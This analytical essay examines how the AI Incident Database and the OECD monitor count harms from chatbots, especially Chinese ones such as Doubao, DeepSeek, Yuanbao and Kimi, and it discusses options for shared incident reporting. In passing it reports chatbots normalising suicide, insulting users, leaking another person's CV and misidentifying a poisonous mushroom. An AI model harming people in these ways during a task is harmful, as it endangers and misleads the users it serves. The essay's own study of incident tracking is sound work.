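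Editors at the AI Incident Database attach later articles, lawsuits and regulators' decisions to the original incident, however much time has passed. For example, the database has one record, with three reports attached, for Seedance 2.0, the ByteDance video generator that someone used to make a realistic clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt. The OECD's monitor has three separate entries, dated 12, 13 and 14 February 2026. The first is titled *Seedance 2.0 AI Video Generator Causes Copyright Infringement Concerns and Investigation*, and the machine-written explanation in the third calls the product "Synthesia 2.0".

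People edit the AI Incident Database, so it grows more slowly than the OECD's monitor. It held over 750 incidents in September 2024, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), and its numbering had passed 1,790 by December 2026. That is roughly 40 new incidents a month, compared with at least 300 incidents and hazards in the OECD's monitor.

The editors also have to find the stories, and Atherton and McGregor tell them to search local outlets and non-English terms "when feasible". Atherton and McGregor acknowledge that English-language reporting, wealthy countries and prominent companies are probably overrepresented. They prefer public documents and independent journalism as sources. Many Chinese cases begin as social media posts, which they accept when a post is the only direct evidence.

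### Counting the Chinese products

The AI Incident Database has a page for each company or product, listing the incidents connected with it. The table's counts come from the *ChatGPT* page and those for Character.ai, DeepSeek, ByteDance, Baidu and YuanBao. The longer pages show only some of their incidents, so their counts are minimums.

| Page | Incidents | Page as of | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
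| ChatGPT | at least 32 | 30 November 2026 | Suicides, planned violence, false legal citations, propaganda |
| Character.ai | at least 11 | June 2026 | Suicide, self-harm, sexual content, impersonation |
| DeepSeek | at least 8 | 4 December 2026 | Hacking, propaganda, copying of models, leaked data |
| ByteDance | 3 | 4 December 2026 | Copied videos, Seedance, a French terrorism case |
| Baidu | 3 | 3 December 2026 | Driverless taxis |
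| Yuanbao | at least 1 | 2026 | An insult to a user |

These incident counts don't follow the number of users. Character.AI has a small fraction of Doubao's audience, but it has at least 11 listed incidents, while Doubao has none under ByteDance. The counts don't follow the number of Chinese press reports either. ByteDance's page doesn't include the cancelled flight or the burial date, and Baidu's doesn't include the lawyer whom its AI called a convict, even though he won in court.

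ByteDance appears in a case about a French teenager who allegedly used ChatGPT to plan attacks on schools. The editors listed the company as a developer because TikTok's recommendations may also have played a part. A researcher who counted only the incidents listed under ByteDance would include this case but miss all the incidents involving Doubao users in China.

The database does include incidents in China. All three Baidu incidents happened there, including one in which a driverless taxi caused a pedestrian minor injuries. Collisions happen on public roads in front of witnesses and police, so they are more likely to be reported than a harmful conversation on someone's phone, which may be known only to a child who doesn't want anyone to read it.

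The only Yuanbao record concerns the user who asked for help with code in January. Screenshots first appeared on RedNote, a Chinese social network, and the case reached the database through Business Insider's *A popular Chinese chatbot told a user their coding request was 'stupid'* (2026). This suggests that a Chinese case is more likely to be included once an English-language outlet covers it, though this is only one example. The record has one report attached, compared with 38 for the Florida teenager's suicide.

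The difference is clearest for tests of companion apps. The database lists an incident in which investigators posed as minors on Character.AI and met characters that tried to groom them. Southern Metropolis Daily tested ByteDance's Maoxiang in the same way, but the database's ByteDance page doesn't list that test. The current guide excludes failures that occur only in tests, so editors could reasonably leave out both, but including only the American one makes Character.AI look worse by comparison.

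DeepSeek has the most incidents of any Chinese chatbot maker in the table, but almost none concern its app. In one, a China-linked espionage group used a hacking tool with a DeepSeek model to break into nine organisations. In another, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts to copy its model's abilities. The incident most relevant to users in distress is a Substack writer's report that Claude, GPT and DeepSeek all normalised suicide during a long, unhappy conversation. No incident shown on the page involves a user harmed in China.

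Even this count depends on how editors name companies. The AI Incident Database has a separate page, *DeepSeek AI*, that apparently describes the same company and adds a ninth incident, about software packages that language models had made up.

### What the OECD's monitor catches

The OECD's monitor covers Chinese chatbots better. Its *AI Misidentification of Mushroom Leads to User Poisoning in China* (2026) describes the most serious case, in which a user asked Doubao to identify wild mushrooms, ate a poisonous one and suffered acute kidney failure. Doubao had reportedly given explicit warnings, so the user shares the blame, but the injury is plausibly linked to its wrong answer. The case would probably meet the AI Incident Database's test too, since the user might not have eaten the mushroom if Doubao hadn't misidentified it.

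The OECD's *Kimi AI Model Leaks User Resume Data, Causing Privacy Breach in China* (2026) describes how the chatbot, during a routine task, gave one user another person's CV, with a real name, phone number and work history. The OECD's monitor also includes Yuanbao's January insult and a less well-known one from February. In the February case, a user in Xi'an asked Yuanbao for a New Year picture and, after several rounds of changes, got one containing abuse. Tencent again blamed a model anomaly, but the second incident makes its earlier claim that the problem was rare a little harder to accept.

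These entries show that the monitor picks up Chinese stories soon after publication. Counting them would be misleading, because the monitor often splits one event across several entries or combines several events in one. At least four entries between January and March 2025 cover worries about DeepSeek's handling of personal data. Two articles from 3 February reported fears that DeepSeek could leak information. The Japanese one is filed under *DeepSeek AI Faces Global Scrutiny Over Data Privacy Concerns* (2025) and the Korean one under *Global Ban on DeepSeek AI App Due to Privacy Concerns* (2025).

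In May 2026, by contrast, the monitor put EchoMe, Zhumengdao and several other companion apps into one entry. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Mental Health Harms and Suicides Among Youth* likewise combines reports of several American suicides. A single entry can therefore cover one rude reply or several deaths.

Some of the monitor's entries are for safety measures rather than harms. In June 2026 it classed the launch of Douyin's upgraded anti-harassment tool as an incident because, according to the machine-written explanation, the tool "directly addresses harm". But an incident has to involve harm, and this tool was meant to reduce it. The monitor also has entries for a Douyin crackdown on misleading AI videos and a similar campaign by several platforms a year later. A company that announces safety measures could therefore end up with more entries than one that does nothing.

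The December 2025 entry on the Doubao phone describes real harm, but the classifier filed it under harm to human or fundamental rights, a category that also covers far more serious harms than a locked shopping app. Someone who sorted the data by type of harm would think the episode was worse than it was.

Entries about companies outside China contain similar errors. The monitor includes a ChatGPT outage in July 2026, although by the entry's own explanation the outage caused no harm under the definition (OECD, *Global Outage Disrupts OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Services*, 2026). For China, it is more practical to use the monitor to find articles and then read them than to rely on its totals, which are a poor guide to how many people were harmed.

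Changes in media coverage also may not reflect changes in harm. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the data into 14 themes, such as child safety and privacy, and tracks each theme's share of coverage. If Chinese newspapers wrote about companion apps every day in July because new rules took effect, child safety's share would rise even if children were safer than in June.

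### What a Chinese list could add

Chinese institutions already have much of the information needed for a better list of incidents, in courts' model cases, complaints to consumer platforms and the assessments that companies send to the CAC. The OECD plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions to its monitor, but the companies' assessments, which are probably the most informative source, are not public.

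A separate Chinese list would also make it possible to estimate how much the trackers miss. Suppose that researchers collected 60 Chinese cases from hospitals and courts in a year, that a worldwide tracker had 20, and that three cases appeared on both. The tracker would have caught 3 of the 60, or 5 per cent. If it had the same chance of catching any other case, its 20 cases would imply a total of about

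20 ÷ 0.05 = 400

Biologists use much the same method to count fish in a lake. The numbers here are invented, and the method assumes that cases on one list are no more likely than others to be on the second. That assumption would probably fail, because a shocking death could appear in court records, a newspaper and the tracker, while a quiet case of dependence appeared in none of them. The overlap would then be too large and the estimate of 400 too low, though still better than no estimate.

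### Users abroad

Chinese companies also serve people outside China, often under different names. Doubao's overseas version is Dola, formerly Cici, according to Wikipedia's *Doubao*. MiniMax offers Talkie as the overseas version of Xingye. Moonshot keeps the name Kimi abroad. After it released K3, more than 70 per cent of its new users came from outside China, according to Sacra's *Moonshot AI*.

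Suppose a 15-year-old in Manila becomes attached to a character on Talkie, MiniMax's companion app, and hurts herself after it encourages her. China's chatbot rules cover services for the public in mainland China, so MiniMax probably has no duty to report this to the CAC. Her parents could complain to the company or to Philippine officials, but those officials might have no rules on companion chatbots and no easy way to obtain the conversations. The trackers might record the case if a local newspaper reported it. An editor who didn't know that MiniMax makes Talkie might then file it under the app's name alone, and nobody searching for Xingye, MiniMax's Chinese version of the app, would find it.

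Her chances would be better in some other places. A family in California could sue under the state's companion chatbot law if the app was available there. In the European Union, the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, but this duty may not cover a companion app that runs on a smaller model.

Foreign regulators can act against a Chinese chatbot. In February 2025 South Korea suspended new downloads of DeepSeek's app until it complied with local privacy law, and DeepSeek began appointing a local representative, according to the OECD's *South Korea Suspends DeepSeek AI Downloads Over Privacy Concerns* (2025). A local representative gives officials someone to question. But this case concerned data collection, which is easier for officials to check than harm from a conversation.

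### Models that other people run

Downloaded models are even harder to track. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai have all released models that anyone can run on their own computers. If a company in Brazil builds a companion app on one of Alibaba's Qwen models, the Brazilian company holds the conversations, and neither Alibaba nor the CAC normally sees them. A Brazilian regulator might learn of a death but not which model the app used. Even if the regulator identified the model, the app's maker could have changed it or given it dangerous instructions.

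In that case it would often be unfair to blame Alibaba. But someone would still need to know that the model was Qwen, because a weakness in the model could affect hundreds of other apps. Under the AI Incident Database's rules, editors should not guess the developer from a system's style or popularity. This prevents false accusations, but it also leaves some records without a developer. In MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, the developer was unknown in almost half of reported incidents.

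A missing developer's name can make the Chinese figures too low or too high. Harm from a foreign app that secretly runs on Qwen would not count against Alibaba. When hackers use a DeepSeek model and investigators identify it, the incident appears on DeepSeek's page, though it is not evidence about the app that people in China use for homework. To track consumer safety, a tracker would need to record the model and the app separately. The AI Incident Database has fields for this, but its editors can fill them in only if a source names both.

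### Proposals for shared reporting

The OECD has gone furthest towards a common system. Its 2025 paper *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident, according to the abstract. Countries could use the same form while keeping their own laws on who has to fill it in. The OECD also wants a central repository, because reporting may be compulsory in one country and voluntary in another. China isn't an OECD member, but a Chinese ministry or university could still use the criteria.

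The AI Incident Database accepts that no single database can index everything, and has planned a system of shared incident numbers that would let databases in different countries and languages exchange records. Software engineers already use shared numbers for security flaws, so a company in Shenzhen and another in Seattle can confirm they are fixing the same bug. A Chinese institute could keep its own database, in Chinese and under Chinese law, and share only the records it chose.

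Neither plan would help much without compulsory reporting. Trackers have relied mainly on citizens' reports, volunteers and irregular donations, according to CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, which recommends combining compulsory, voluntary and public reports. Compulsory reports would matter most for Chinese chatbots, because volunteers can't read the conversations.

The United Nations might suit China better, since China and the United States are both members. In 2025 the General Assembly agreed to set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. American and Chinese officials also held talks on AI risks in Geneva in 2024. None of these was designed mainly to collect incident reports, but countries could use any of them to agree on what a report should contain.

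Privacy is the most serious objection. A useful report on a suicide might include the victim's age, illness and last messages. Removing the name isn't always enough, because neighbours would recognise a 15-year-old from a small town who died in a certain week. Sending such a file abroad would raise further legal problems. But most comparisons don't require the file. A country could share the month, an age band, the product, the type of harm and whether the chatbot offered help, without sending the conversation abroad.

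Governments' reluctance to share incident data is harder to design around. Chinese officials may not want foreigners to know how many young people a flagship industry has harmed, and American officials would be equally cautious about disclosing incidents that reveal a weakness in their own systems. Each side would also expect the other to use the data against it. In July 2026 the US government accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's model and using banned chips, according to the OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026). If a Chinese official had sent Washington a list of Kimi's failures the month before, they might have regretted it. It could be easier to start by sharing data on crisis response, because a better way to answer a suicidal teenager gives neither country a military advantage.

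Companies also have a simpler reason to keep quiet, which is that reporting more harm makes their products look more dangerous. Large AI companies track incidents and share some information about them but keep most of it confidential, according to a summary of the OECD's work on trends by UkrINTEI, a Ukrainian research institute. If two chatbots each harmed 100 people a year, and one maker reported 50 cases while the other reported five, the first chatbot would look ten times as dangerous. This disadvantage would be much smaller if every maker had the same duty to report and the published figures included the number of users. It wouldn't disappear, since a company that looked harder for harm would still find more of it.
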